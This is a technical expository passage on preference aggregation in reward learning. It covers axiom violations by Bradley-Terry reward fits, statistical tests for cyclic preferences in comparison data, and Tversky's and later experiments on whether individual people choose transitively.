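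They prove that fitting violates both when scores are weighted sums of fixed features. The result covers the logistic loss and a wide class of other convex losses. It holds even if every judge ranks all the responses and each judge's ranking comes from a weighted sum of the same features.

Their counterexample starts with three responses described by two features: A at (2, 1), B at (1, 1) and C at (0, 0). Most judges value the sum of the features and rank the responses A, B, C. The rest dislike the first feature, ignore the second and rank them C, B, A. Because the two rankings are the reverse of each other, the best fit puts B's score halfway between A's and C's. A weighted sum of the features can do this only if the second feature has zero weight, so the fitted score is a multiple of the first feature.

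Ge and colleagues then add a response C′ at (−0.01, 0.02), almost identical to C. Both groups prefer C′ to C, the first because the sum of its features is 0.01 higher and the second because its first feature is 0.01 lower. But the fitted score depends only on the first feature and ranks C′ below C. They also add near-copies of A and B, which leaves the best fit almost unchanged.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the two responses in the unanimous pair differ only by a vanishing amount. Choosing the wrong one would hardly matter to anyone. The theorem proves that the fit can violate unanimity, but not that the violations are large or common.

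The failure of Pareto optimality depends on restricting scores to weighted sums. If each response can have any score and judges compare all pairs equally often, the fitted scores follow the Borda order, which puts A above B whenever every judge does. In that case, any judge who prefers B to a third response C also prefers A to C, so A has the higher Borda score. Majority consistency fails even with unrestricted scores, as the 0.51 example shows.

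Pareto optimality can fail even with a more flexible model. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove this in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* for scores that are polynomials of any fixed degree, or outputs of a small neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width and suitably bounded weights. They choose the data after fixing the model, and their counterexample has 8 responses for polynomials of degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. If the dataset were fixed first, a polynomial of high enough degree could give each response its own score, which would remove the violation provided judges compared all pairs equally often.

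Hollender and Kraiczy treat the judges as principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, that a developer wants a model to follow. A violation of Pareto optimality then means that a response that is both less helpful and more harmful gets a higher reward. They explain the failure as competition for a limited range of scores. Disagreements keep the scores from growing, and comparisons that are common or involve large differences in features have the most influence on how the fit uses that range. They prove that, under further assumptions, a linear reward respects unanimity if the feature differences between compared responses have the same length and point equally in all directions. The reward can still violate majority consistency under these conditions.

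Changing the fitting method is another option. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes an algorithm for linear rewards. In tests on synthetic and real preference data, the algorithm produced fewer violations of both axioms than a linear Bradley-Terry model.

### Average utility

A fit can also serve users poorly on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, suppose that each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses A over B with a probability given by the logistic function of β · (u(A) − u(B)), where β measures how reliably users choose the response they like more (it is unrelated to the β in direct preference optimisation). A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio, with unlimited data, of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves.

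If each user supplies one comparison and there are many responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

When the Bradley-Terry fit is used to pick the top response, its distortion is at most the square of the lower limit for any method, provided the two responses in each pair are drawn independently from the same distribution. For β = 5, where a user chooses a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 in 99.3% of comparisons, the lower limit is 2.5 and the fit's upper bound is 6.4. No method can avoid some loss, because votes don't record how strongly people feel. Gölz and colleagues also prove that the fit's guarantee is strictly worse than the best possible one.

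The loss can be much greater when training also has to keep the language model close to its starting point. In one example with β = 5, responses A, B and C have utilities of 0.2, 0 and 1 for 97% of users, and 0, 1 and 0 for the other 3%. C has the highest average utility, and A's average of 0.194 is well above B's 0.03. In a direct comparison, 71% of users would choose A over B.

But suppose C is 150 times as common in the data as A or B, so nearly all comparisons are against C. A beats C 3.2% of the time, while B beats C 3.6% of the time because a few users love B, so the fit ranks C first, B second and A last. This does no harm if the trained model can produce C. But if the starting model almost never produces C, and the penalty for drifting from that model keeps C rare, training shifts the model towards B instead of A. Average utility can then end up at less than a sixth of what it could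 have been. Gölz and colleagues prove that the ratio of the best achievable average utility to the actual one can grow exponentially with β. If the two responses in a pair aren't drawn independently, the ratio can be arbitrarily large even for a fixed β.

This example requires the compared responses to come from a very different source than the starting model. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the loss can be when the two sources match, as they roughly do when judges compare responses from the model about to be trained. They are also concerned about Arena's leaderboard, which compares new and highly ranked models more often than others. But their bounds are for the worst possible population of users, so they don't measure how far the actual rankings are from average utility.

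### Whether real data avoid the bad cases

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that training on fitted rewards works so well in practice, although it can violate such basic axioms, because the violations disappear under mild assumptions. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), the condition is that a single evaluator labels each comparison. The fit then satisfies pairwise majority consistency and ranks a Condorcet winner first.

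Typical reward datasets have one label per pair, so the majority for a pair is just that label, and scores that agree with the labels may not agree with the population. In the 0.51 example, suppose a different judge labels each of the three pairs. A wins both of its comparisons in only 26% of such datasets, while B wins both of its comparisons in 49%. In another 25%, the labels form a cycle and the fitted scores are equal. The scores match the labels whenever the labels form an order, yet they put B first almost twice as often as A.

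The fitted scores are easier to defend when people differ in a regular way. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted order matches the order of average utilities if users' deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every response (with a mild condition on its shape). This is plausible if the deviations come mostly from carelessness, but much less plausible if some responses are divisive and others aren't. In one of their simulations, the responses with the highest average utility were worth a great deal to half the population and nothing to the other half. The fitted scores closely followed the Borda scores, which ranked these divisive responses well below others with lower average utility.

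Siththaranjan and colleagues also studied a public dataset in which annotators judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. A model trained only on the helpfulness labels did so for 52%, and one trained only on the harmlessness labels for 4%, but the harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. They conclude that combining conflicting objectives in one reward is one cause of jailbreaks. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of Borda scoring from that of the conflict itself, since any single score would have to trade helpfulness against harmlessness.

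## How to test whether a table of comparisons is consistent

A Bradley-Terry fit returns an order for any data, so we have to check the comparisons themselves for evidence that an order exists. The smallest useful experiment is to compare every pair of three responses many times. Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 comparisons, B beats C in 60 of 100, and C beats A in 60 of 100. These counts suggest a Condorcet cycle. Evenly matched responses can also produce counts like these by chance, so we use a statistical test to calculate how often that would happen.

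A table of comparisons may be inconsistent because the majorities form a cycle, because the probabilities violate strong transitivity without a cycle, or because they break only the product rule. Each of these needs its own test, and all the tests depend on how the labels were collected.

### Whose preference is being tested

To test whether one person is consistent, the researcher needs to have that person judge each pair repeatedly, with other pairs in between so that they don't simply repeat a remembered answer. To test a population, the researcher should pick judges from it at random. A population can have a cycle when none of its members does, as Condorcet's three groups showed, so a cycle in pooled labels is not evidence that any individual is inconsistent.

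The standard tests treat every label as an independent draw. Suppose ten annotators each label all three pairs ten times and never change their minds. A 60-40 split then means that six of the ten annotators prefer A to B, and the test would overstate the evidence tenfold because it counts each annotator ten times.

Dependence between labels can also hide a cycle. In *Modeling Heterogeneity in Ranked Responses by Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood*, Francis, Dittrich and Hatzinger (2010) analysed a survey that asked Europeans to rank six sources of scientific information, and converted the rankings into pairs. They point out that if a ranking puts A above B and B above C, it must also put A above C. If many people rank three responses at random, the number of pooled labels that point one way around the loop has only a third of the variance it would have if the labels were independent. A test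 that assumes independence and is meant to have a 5% false alarm rate would then have a rate below 0.1%, and it would miss many real cycles. Resampling whole annotators, rather than single labels, corrects the error in both cases.

A language model's preferences are specific to its instructions and sampling settings. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked models to compare all 1,225 pairs of 50 items. They used four wordings of the instructions, showed each pair in both orders, labelled the two options with random letters, and sampled several answers for each combination. They then tested the consistency of the pooled answers and, separately, of the answers for each wording and order. A cycle that appears only in the pooled answers might come from mixing several consistent sets of preferences.

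### Collecting comparisons that can show a cycle

A table of comparisons can be tested for consistency only if the comparisons form closed loops, such as A with B, B with C, and C with A. Without loops, every set of probabilities has scores that fit it, and Seshadri and Ugander (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*, call a test meaningless in that case. A typical reward dataset, however large, therefore can't reveal a cycle, because each response appears in only one pair. Even in a table with loops, no test can check a pair that nobody compared, as Makur and Singh (2024) point out in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*. A developer with an ordinary reward dataset could choose some prompts, take three or more responses to each, and collect labels for every pair of responses to the same prompt.

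Each pair also needs repeated labels. If a judge compares three responses by tossing a fair coin for each pair, two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so a cycle appears a quarter of the time. When the responses are evenly matched, taking the majority of 101 labels per pair produces cycles just as often. More labels do give a better estimate of how far each probability is from one half.

Position bias can create a cycle. Suppose a judge has no preference among A, B and C but picks whichever response comes first 60% of the time. If A always comes before B, B before C, and C before A, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 60% of the time. Position bias can also hide a cycle. Suppose those 60% rates are the judge's true preferences, but showing A before C lowers C's chance of winning by 15 percentage points. C then beats A only 45% of the time, and the data give the order A,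 B, C.

If the bias shifts the log odds by the same amount for every pair, showing each pair equally often in both orders corrects the majorities, so the response with the higher true score wins more often. The averaged rates can still break the product rule. Suppose the true scores of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and coming first adds 3 to a response's score. Averaged over the two orders, A beats B and B beats C 55% of the time, so by the product rule A should beat C 60% of the time, but the actual average is 63%. The researcher can avoid this by keeping the two orders separate and fitting one extra number for the advantage of coming first, as sports statisticians do for home teams.

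The treatment of ties must be settled before the test. Dropping ties and counting each as half a win for both responses give the same majority but different odds. Suppose that, with ties dropped, the votes follow Bradley-Terry, with A beating B 60% of the time, B beating C 60% and A beating C 69%. If judges declare a tie in half of the A-B and B-C comparisons but only a tenth of the A-C comparisons, counting ties as half-wins changes these figures to 55%, 55% and 67%. The product rule would then require A to beat C 60% of the time, not 67%. Dropping ties avoids this problem but restricts the conclusion to cases where judges have a preference.

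Chawla and colleagues report that language models often refuse to choose between two options, especially in ethical dilemmas, and may describe their picks as random. Forcing a choice can produce random picks, which move every probability towards one half without changing the majority but can break the product rule.

### Counting circular triads

In 1940 Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed a measure for a judge who compares every pair once. They counted circular triads, which are sets of three items whose labels form a cycle. There is no need to inspect every triple. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one item beats the other two, and an item with w wins does this in w(w − 1)/2 triples. With n items,

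circular triads = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ w(w − 1)/2

Suppose five responses win 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1 of their four comparisons. They form ten triples. A response with s wins beats both others in s(s − 1)/2 triples, so 6 + 1 + 1 = 8 triples have a clear winner and the other two are circular. Five items can have at most five circular triples. Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient of consistence is one minus the number of circular triples divided by that maximum, which here is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

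A low count of circular triads among five items is weak evidence of consistency, because a judge tossing coins would average only 2.5. Such a judge would produce none 12% of the time, so even a perfect record isn't significant at the 5% level. With six items, that chance falls to 2%.

The null hypothesis here is that the judge is guessing. Rejecting it shows that the judge has some consistent preferences, but not that all of them fit one order. A circular triad doesn't rule out an order either, because noisy labels from a judge who follows Bradley-Terry exactly can also contain circular triads.

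Counting triads in a table of majorities removes most of this noise, but the count is a poor measure of how far the table is from an order. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* makes this criticism. If ten responses are in a perfect order except that the last beats the first, this single reversal creates eight circular triads. If instead the third response beats the first and the sixth beats the fourth, the two reversals create only two.

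### Testing for a majority cycle

Weak transitivity is a set of inequalities, and Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne showed in 1985 how to test it with a likelihood ratio. For the 60-40 example, the calculation is as follows:

1. Without restrictions, the probabilities that make the data most likely are the observed shares, 0.6 for each pair.
2. Weak transitivity requires at least one of the three majorities to disappear. The best fit lowers one probability, say p(C,A), to just under one half and leaves the others at 0.6.
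3. The statistic is twice the loss in log likelihood, 2 × (60 log(0.6/0.5) + 40 log(0.4/0.5)) = 4.03.

The usual 5% threshold for one degree of freedom, 3.84, is too strict. The transitive case hardest to tell from a cycle has p(C,A) at exactly one half and clear majorities in the other two pairs. C then loses to A in about half of all samples, and those samples fit weak transitivity perfectly, so their statistic is zero. The statistic follows the chi-squared distribution only in the other half, so the correct threshold is 2.71. The statistic for the 60-40 data exceeds this, with a p-value of 0.02. With 12 wins to 8 in each pair, the statistic is 0.81 and the p-value is 0.18.

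The evidence for a cycle is only as strong as the evidence for its weakest majority. If A beat B 90 to 10, B beat C 90 to 10, and C beat A 52 to 48, the statistic would be 0.16. The data would fit Bradley-Terry very poorly, but the true majority could easily prefer A to C, in which case there would be no cycle.

With more than three responses, the test requires finding the order that best fits the data. Each majority that an order reverses adds to the statistic, so finding this order is the feedback arc set problem again, with different weights. The threshold is also harder to derive because several majorities may be close to one half at once, so simulation is usually the practical way to set it.

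### Testing strong transitivity

Strong transitivity can fail without a cycle, as it did for the frogs. Chawla and colleagues measure the failure by ranking the items by Borda score and computing a deficit for every triple. If A ranks above B and B above C, the deficit is how far p(A,C) falls below the larger of p(A,B) and p(B,C), or zero if it doesn't. For example, if p(A,B) is 0.6, p(B,C) is 0.8 and p(A,C) is 0.7, the deficit is 0.1. The test statistic is the average deficit over all triples.

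Sampling error makes this average positive even when strong transitivity holds, because the larger of two noisy estimates tends to be too high. For three evenly matched responses in an order fixed beforehand, with 20 labels per pair, the expected deficit is about 0.09. The observed deficit should therefore be compared with what noise alone would produce. Chawla and colleagues fit an increasing curve that predicts each probability from the gap between two Borda scores. They then simulate 1,000 datasets from this curve, with the same number of comparisons per pair as the real data, and count how many have a deficit at least as large as the observed one.

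The test doesn't require the curve to be logistic, so it depends much less on a specific formula than a Bradley-Terry test does. But it uses gaps between Borda scores in place of gaps between true scores, an approximation that Chawla and colleagues justify for scores close to their average. If a few items are far better or worse than the rest, the simulated noise may be slightly wrong, which matters when the result is borderline. Chawla and colleagues call the violations they find intransitivity, but a deficit that exceeds the noise refutes only strong transitivity. Showing that majority preferences form a cycle requires the test of weak transitivity.

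### Testing the product rule

The likelihood-ratio test of Bradley-Terry compares the observed wins with those that the fitted scores predict:

G² = 2 Σ observed × log(observed/predicted)

The sum covers both possible results of every pair. In the 60-40 example, the fitted scores are equal, so the model predicts 50 wins each way. Then

G² = 2 × 3 × (60 log(60/50) + 40 log(40/50)) = 12.1

If every pair has data, the degrees of freedom are the number of pairs minus the n − 1 free score differences, which equals (n − 1)(n − 2)/2. That is one for three responses and 36 for ten. With one degree of freedom, the 5% threshold is 3.84, so a statistic of 12.1 (p ≈ 0.0005) rejects the model. With 12 wins to 8 in each pair, the proportions are the same but the statistic is only 2.4 (p = 0.12), so the test doesn't reject the model.

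The odds around the loop multiply to 1.5³ ≈ 3.4, but the product rule requires 1. The logarithm of this product has a variance of about the sum of 1/wins + 1/losses over the three pairs. With 100 comparisons per pair, the 95% interval for the product runs from 1.7 to 6.7, which excludes 1. With 20, it runs from 0.7 to 16, so the smaller dataset can't distinguish perfect consistency from a strong cycle.

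Planning the number of labels in advance avoids such a result. The table gives about how many labels per pair are needed to detect a cycle 80% of the time, if each response in the cycle beats the next with the same probability.

| Probability around the loop | To reject the product rule | To establish a majority cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 16 | 55 |
| 0.6 | 65 | 240 |
| 0.55 | 260 | 960 |
| 0.51 | 6,500 | 24,000 |

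Detecting a majority cycle takes nearly four times as many labels as the product-rule test, because the majority in each of the three pairs has to be clear, while the product-rule test adds up the evidence from all three.

In large tables with few labels per pair, the chi-squared threshold is unreliable. Seshadri and Ugander review a related group of tests, which economists use on choices from longer lists. In simulations, these tests often rejected data generated by the model being tested, even with extremely large samples. It is safer to fit the scores, simulate many datasets from them with the same numbers of comparisons, and count how often the simulated statistic is at least as large as the one from the real data.

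### Measuring misfit with few labels per pair

Makur and Singh measure the squared distance between the true probabilities and the closest Bradley-Terry table. The squared difference between the observed share and the prediction is too large on average because it includes sampling error. They correct for this by replacing the square of the observed share with w(w − 1)/(k(k − 1)), where w is the number of times A wins in k comparisons with B. This is the share of pairs of comparisons in which A wins both, and on average it equals p², where p is the true probability that A beats B.

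Suppose the model predicts a win rate of one half. If an item wins 12 of 20 comparisons, the squared difference between the observed and predicted rates is 0.01. Correcting for sampling noise lowers this to −0.003, so the data show no sign of misfit. For 60 wins out of 100, the corrected estimate is 0.008. The method needs at least two comparisons per pair, because one label isn't enough to distinguish misfit from noise.

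Their 2024 test finds the closest table with a random walk that moves from response to response and favours winners. If the two presentation orders agree, Bradley-Terry holds exactly when, over time, the walk moves from A to B as often as from B to A for every pair. In *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, Makur and Singh (2025) instead fit scores directly, which lets them test Thurstone's model and others with a known curve. They fit on half of the data and measure the misfit on the other half.

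They applied this version to votes from Arena, using the models that appeared most often. For small groups of models, about 10% of random splits of the data exceeded the threshold, which was set so that consistent data would exceed it 5% of the time. For 21 models, about 60% did. They conclude that groups of about nine models fit well. But adding models also makes the test more sensitive, so part of the increase may come from better detection rather than worse fit. They also kept the two presentation orders separate but didn't model any advantage from being shown first, so position bias among voters would count as misfit.

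### How many comparisons a large table needs

A test of the whole table can detect inconsistency even when each pair has too few labels to judge on its own. Suppose judges compare each pair of n responses k times, and the probabilities differ from the closest Bradley-Terry table by ε on average (as a root mean square). The squared differences add up to a signal of about n²ε². The random error in each term is about 1/k, and the errors in the n² terms partly cancel, leaving a total error of about n/k. The test can therefore detect the signal when ε² is larger than about 1/(nk).

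Makur and Singh prove that their test achieves this and that no other test can do better by more than a constant factor. With the same number of labels per pair, quadrupling the number of responses halves the smallest misfit the test can detect. The theorem concerns misfit spread over the whole table. One strong cycle among three responses out of a hundred barely changes the average, so a researcher who suspects such a cycle should test those three responses directly.

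Seshadri and Ugander give a similar limit for the total number of comparisons, which must grow at least in proportion to n/δ². The total variation distance δ is the largest difference in the probability of any event between the true distribution and the closest one that fits the model. The number of pairs grows with n², so the number of labels needed per pair can fall as the table grows. Testing Luce's axiom on every possible list of options would be impractical, because the number of choices needed grows exponentially with n. Luce roughly estimated that comparing two options' odds in a pair with their odds in a list of three would take thousands of observations.

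These results describe how the requirement grows and leave out the constants, so they can't replace a simulation when planning a particular experiment.

### Separating the ranking from the cycles

*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) introduced HodgeRank, which splits pairwise data into a part that comes from scores and a part that goes around in loops. The relative sizes of the two parts show how much of a table fits one order, which a p-value doesn't measure. The method suits log odds because, under the product rule, the log odds around any loop add up to zero.

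When every pair has data and equal weight, the score of a response is the sum of its log odds against the others, divided by n. The ranking part for each pair is the difference between two scores, and whatever remains is the cyclic part. In the 60-40 cycle all the scores are zero, so the log odds of 0.41 are entirely cyclic. The earlier example, in which A beat both B and C with probability 0.51 and B beat C with probability 0.99, is less obvious:

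| Pair | Log odds | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.04 | −1.49 | 1.53 |
| B over C | 4.60 | 3.06 | 1.53 |
| C over A | −0.04 | −1.57 | 1.53 |

The cyclic part accounts for a third of the total squared log odds, but the majorities still rank the responses in the order A, B, C. A Condorcet cycle would need a cyclic part larger than 1.57, enough to outweigh the ranking part in every pair. A large cyclic part therefore shows that the product rule fails, but doesn't by itself show that the responses have no order.

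When some pairs are missing, the method adds a third component, called harmonic, for inconsistency in longer loops that no triangles fill in. In the earlier loop of four responses, no three responses were all compared with each other, so any inconsistency is harmonic and a search for circular triads would find nothing.

Sampling error gives real data some cyclic part even when the true cyclic part is zero, and a pair with 20 wins to 0 has infinite observed log odds. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model* handles both problems by modelling the wins directly, with a prior that pulls small cyclic values towards zero and mostly leaves large ones alone. The cyclic part has (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 dimensions, the same as the degrees of freedom in the likelihood-ratio test. The model gives the probability, given the data and the prior, that the table satisfies strong, moderate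 or weak transitivity, or none of them, without a separate test for each condition. It also estimates values for pairs that nobody compared, but these estimates depend heavily on the prior.

The ranking part differs from a Bradley-Terry fit to wins and losses. In the table above, the ranking part implies that A beats B with probability 0.18 and the Bradley-Terry fit gives 0.33, though both rank B first.

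### What a rejection can mean

With enough labels, the product-rule test rejects Bradley-Terry over departures that hardly matter and leave the order of the responses intact. With about 78,000 labels per pair, it would usually detect that A beats C with probability 0.70 when the rule predicts 0.69. Occasional guessing has a larger effect. Suppose a judge follows Bradley-Terry in 90% of comparisons, preferring A to B and B to C with probability 0.9 each, and guesses at random in the rest. Those two probabilities drop to 0.86 overall, from which the product rule predicts 0.97 for A over C, but the judge picks A with probability only 0.94.

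Small departures from Bradley-Terry can still affect a ranking when responses are closely matched. Makur and Singh prove that, with n responses, a departure on the order of 1/√n is enough to make their random-walk ranking differ from the Borda ranking. With a fixed number of labels per pair, their test can't detect departures much smaller than this, so a table that narrowly passes may still give different rankings under different methods.

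Searching for cycles and then testing the most striking one also gives false alarms. Ten responses contain 120 triples, and the product-rule test at the 5% level would reject about six of them on average even if the model were exactly true. Testing a suspicious triple therefore requires fresh labels or a threshold that accounts for the number of triples searched.

Fitted Bradley-Terry scores always put the items in one order, so they can't show whether the judges' preferences contain cycles. A classifier that predicts each pair directly, without scoring the items, can produce cycles, but these may be errors on pairs with little training data. The only way to find out is to collect new labels from the judges.

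## Do individual people choose transitively?

A cycle in pooled labels may mean only that annotators disagree. Psychologists have argued since 1969 about whether a single person's choices can also form a cycle. Most of their evidence comes from choices between gambles, which researchers can repeat many times with the same person.

### Tversky's gambles

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce cycles. Earlier experiments had found no significant ones, and he suspected this was because nobody had chosen the options with a mechanism for cycles in mind. He proposed one such mechanism, a rule called a lexicographic semiorder. An employer using it hires the more intelligent of two applicants if their IQs differ by more than three points, and otherwise the more experienced. Suppose applicants A, B and C have IQs of 120, 122 and 124, and A has the most experience and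 C the least. The employer prefers A to B and B to C because of experience, but C to A because their IQs differ by four points.

Tversky built five gambles to trigger the same rule:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

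Each card showed a gamble's prize as a number and its chance of winning as the black part of a disc. The discs of neighbouring gambles looked nearly the same, so Tversky expected some people to pick the one with the larger prize. The difference in chances between a and e was obvious, so he expected the same people to pick e.

He screened 18 Harvard undergraduates by showing them the four neighbouring pairs and the pair a-e three times each. Eight of them chose the larger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs and also preferred e to a. Over five weekly sessions, these eight made 20 choices for each of the ten pairs, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier choices harder to remember. They knew they would play one of their chosen gambles for real money.

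Six of the eight participants violated weak stochastic transitivity in their observed choices. The first chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but also chose e over a 85% of the time. Another explained afterwards that he took the higher payoff when the difference between two gambles was small and the higher probability when it was big. He didn't think this could lead to intransitive choices, but he wasn't sure. When Tversky explained transitivity to the participants, they were almost certain that their own preferences were transitive.

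The number of students who met the screening criterion depended on how the gambles were spaced. Among 36 other students, 13 met it with the gambles in the table, 6 when Tversky doubled the steps between the chances of winning, and 8 when he cut the steps between prizes from 25 cents to 10. He was testing whether reliable cycles can be produced at all, so his results are weak evidence of how often they occur.

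In a second experiment, 36 undergraduates chose between imaginary college applicants, each described by percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky kept the 15 who mostly ignored small differences in intellectual ability but followed large ones. He estimated how large a difference each of them ignored and gave them five new applicants spaced to match. They compared each pair three times. About 31% of the triples were cyclic, compared with an expected 20% under weak transitivity and 30% under the lexicographic semiorder. But the instructions had told the students that intellectual ability was the most important factor and that the scores might not be perfectly reliable, which comes close to suggesting the rule.

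### Cycles without ignoring anything

The lexicographic semiorder is an extreme case of what Tversky calls the additive difference model. A person following this model compares two options one attribute at a time, converts each difference into an advantage for one option, and adds up the advantages. Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, the resulting preferences are always transitive only if each advantage is proportional to the difference it was converted from.

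To see why, suppose a judge rates three responses from 1 to 3 on three attributes:

| Response | Accuracy | Clarity | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

A, B and C each have ratings that add up to 6, so a judge who counts every point equally is indifferent between them. A judge who squares the differences instead counts a two-point lead as four and a one-point lead as one. For this judge, A beats B by 4 to 2, because A's two-point lead in tone outweighs B's one-point leads in accuracy and clarity. B beats C by the same margin because of its lead in clarity, and C beats A because of its lead in accuracy. The judge's preferences therefore form a cycle, even though every comparison takes all three attributes into account.

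Tversky expected people to compare options attribute by attribute when a display presents them that way. In a debate, for instance, candidates answer the same question in turn, which encourages voters to compare them issue by issue. If each candidate gives a separate speech, voters are more likely to form an overall impression of each one, and preferences based on overall impressions can't form a cycle.

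He also thought that people reason this way outside the laboratory. A buyer might start with a $2,089 car and add power steering, a radio and other extras, each at a price that seems negligible beside the total, until the car costs $2,593. But when comparing that car with the plain one, the same buyer may decide that the extras aren't worth $504.

*Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and Luckman, 2024) compares two types of account of how intransitive choices arise. In compensatory accounts, a strength in one attribute can make up for a weakness in another. In noncompensatory accounts, such as the lexicographic semiorder, it cannot.

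### How strong the evidence for cycles was

Tversky's likelihood-ratio test rejected weak transitivity for five of his eight participants at the 5% level. *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* (Birnbaum and Gutierrez, 2007) notes that the analysis didn't allow each participant to have a different true order, which exaggerated the evidence against transitivity. For the first participant, the choices fit the order a, b, c, d, e with a test statistic of 11.8, where a higher number means a worse fit. The order b, c, d, e, a fits better and lowers the statistic to 9.3.

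Tversky also used the ordinary chi-squared threshold, which is wrong when the restrictions are inequalities. Iverson and Falmagne repeated the analysis in 1985 with the correct distribution, and only one participant's violation remained significant. Their correction had little influence. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), found more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years but fewer than 25 of Iverson and Falmagne's.

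One significant violation among eight people is weak evidence of intransitive choice, especially since Tversky picked these eight from 18 because they seemed likely to produce cycles. The screening was also unreliable. One participant qualified partly by preferring e to a, then chose a over e 85% of the time in the main experiment.

However, 20 choices per pair are too few to rule out cycles. Even a cycle of 70% majorities takes about 55 choices per pair to detect reliably, so a person with a real but moderate cycle could easily have passed the corrected test. In 2005, Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson used Bayesian methods to compare how well competing models account for the data, and their results supported Tversky's conclusion. Regenwetter and colleagues object that the comparison left out the model they consider most plausible, in which a person's ranking changes from one occasion to the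 next.

### When a person's ranking changes

Regenwetter and colleagues illustrate their model with a professor who meets a student three times a week and always picks the meeting place nearest to where she has just taught. On Mondays she ranks the places A, B, C, on Wednesdays B, C, A, and on Fridays C, A, B. Over the year she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Her choices over the year violate weak transitivity, although her ranking on any given day is consistent. This is the same pattern as in Condorcet's voting paradox, with days in place of voters.

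In this mixture model, each choice comes from a ranking that the person holds at that moment, and the rankings can occur in any proportions. The model has a simple test for three options. Consider the statements "A is above B", "B is above C" and "C is above A". A ranking makes either one or two of them true, never all three and never none. Averaged over a person's rankings, the number of true statements must therefore lie between 1 and 2:

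1 ≤ p(A,B) + p(B,C) + p(C,A) ≤ 2

These limits are called the triangle inequalities. Five options form ten triples with two limits each, which makes 20 inequalities. For up to five options, any probabilities that satisfy all the inequalities can come from some mixture of rankings. For six or more, the probabilities must also meet further conditions.

*Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* points out that neither the mixture model nor weak transitivity implies the other. A cycle in which each option beats the next with probability 0.6 violates weak transitivity, but a mixture of rankings can produce it because the sum is 1.8. In Si's example, A beats B with probability 0.9, B beats C with probability 0.9, and A beats C with probability 0.6. These probabilities satisfy weak transitivity, but the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.2, so no mixture of rankings can produce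 them. For three probabilities picked at random, weak transitivity holds three-quarters of the time and the mixture model two-thirds of the time.

The mixture model fitted most of Tversky's participants. Two of the eight satisfied every inequality, five had violations small enough to be due to chance, although one of these was borderline (p = 0.05), and one violated the model significantly. The model fitted even the first participant's striking cycle reasonably well. For gambles a, c and e the sum was 0.70 + 0.60 + 0.85 = 2.15, slightly above the limit of 2, and the p-value for all the inequalities together was 0.34.

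Regenwetter and colleagues then ran their own version with 18 unscreened undergraduates at the University of Illinois. Each student made 818 choices, including 20 for every pair in three sets of five gambles. One set was Tversky's, with prizes raised to between $22.40 and $28.00 to allow for inflation. In another, all the gambles had an expected value of $8.80, to make the choices harder. The remaining set had prizes such as sandwiches, paperbacks and film rentals. The software mixed in unrelated gambles and didn't repeat a pair until at least five other pairs from the same set had appeared.

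With Tversky's gambles, four students' choices fell outside the limits, one of them significantly. With gambles of equal expected value, eight students' choices fell outside, one significantly. With the non-cash prizes, none fell significantly outside. Chance alone could produce two significant results in 54 tests, but both came from the same student, with p below 0.01 each time, which is harder to attribute to chance than violations by two different people.

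These results support the claim that people have a transitive ranking in mind each time they choose. They don't show that one score per gamble would describe a person's choices, because the mixture model allows majority cycles as long as they aren't too strong. A person with a cyclic preference who picked the gamble they liked less a third of the time would also pass the test. In simulations, the test detected 77% of violations on average, but these were probabilities drawn at random from outside the model's limits, so the figure doesn't apply to cycles inside them.

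*Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010), by the same three researchers, recommends abandoning weak transitivity as a model of individual preference. This makes sense for testing whether people are rational. But weak transitivity still matters for fitting scores, because if a person's majority choices form a cycle, no fixed scores can reproduce them, whether the cause is a changing ranking or a truly cyclic preference. Scores that depended on the day would fit the professor's choices, but preference datasets seldom record that kind of information.

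Who counts as intransitive also depends on the criterion. In a brain-imaging study, Kalenscher and colleagues looked for neural signs of intransitive preferences and classified the participants with their own index. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, argue that this index has no basis in a model of choice, and reclassify the same people by weak transitivity and by the mixture model.

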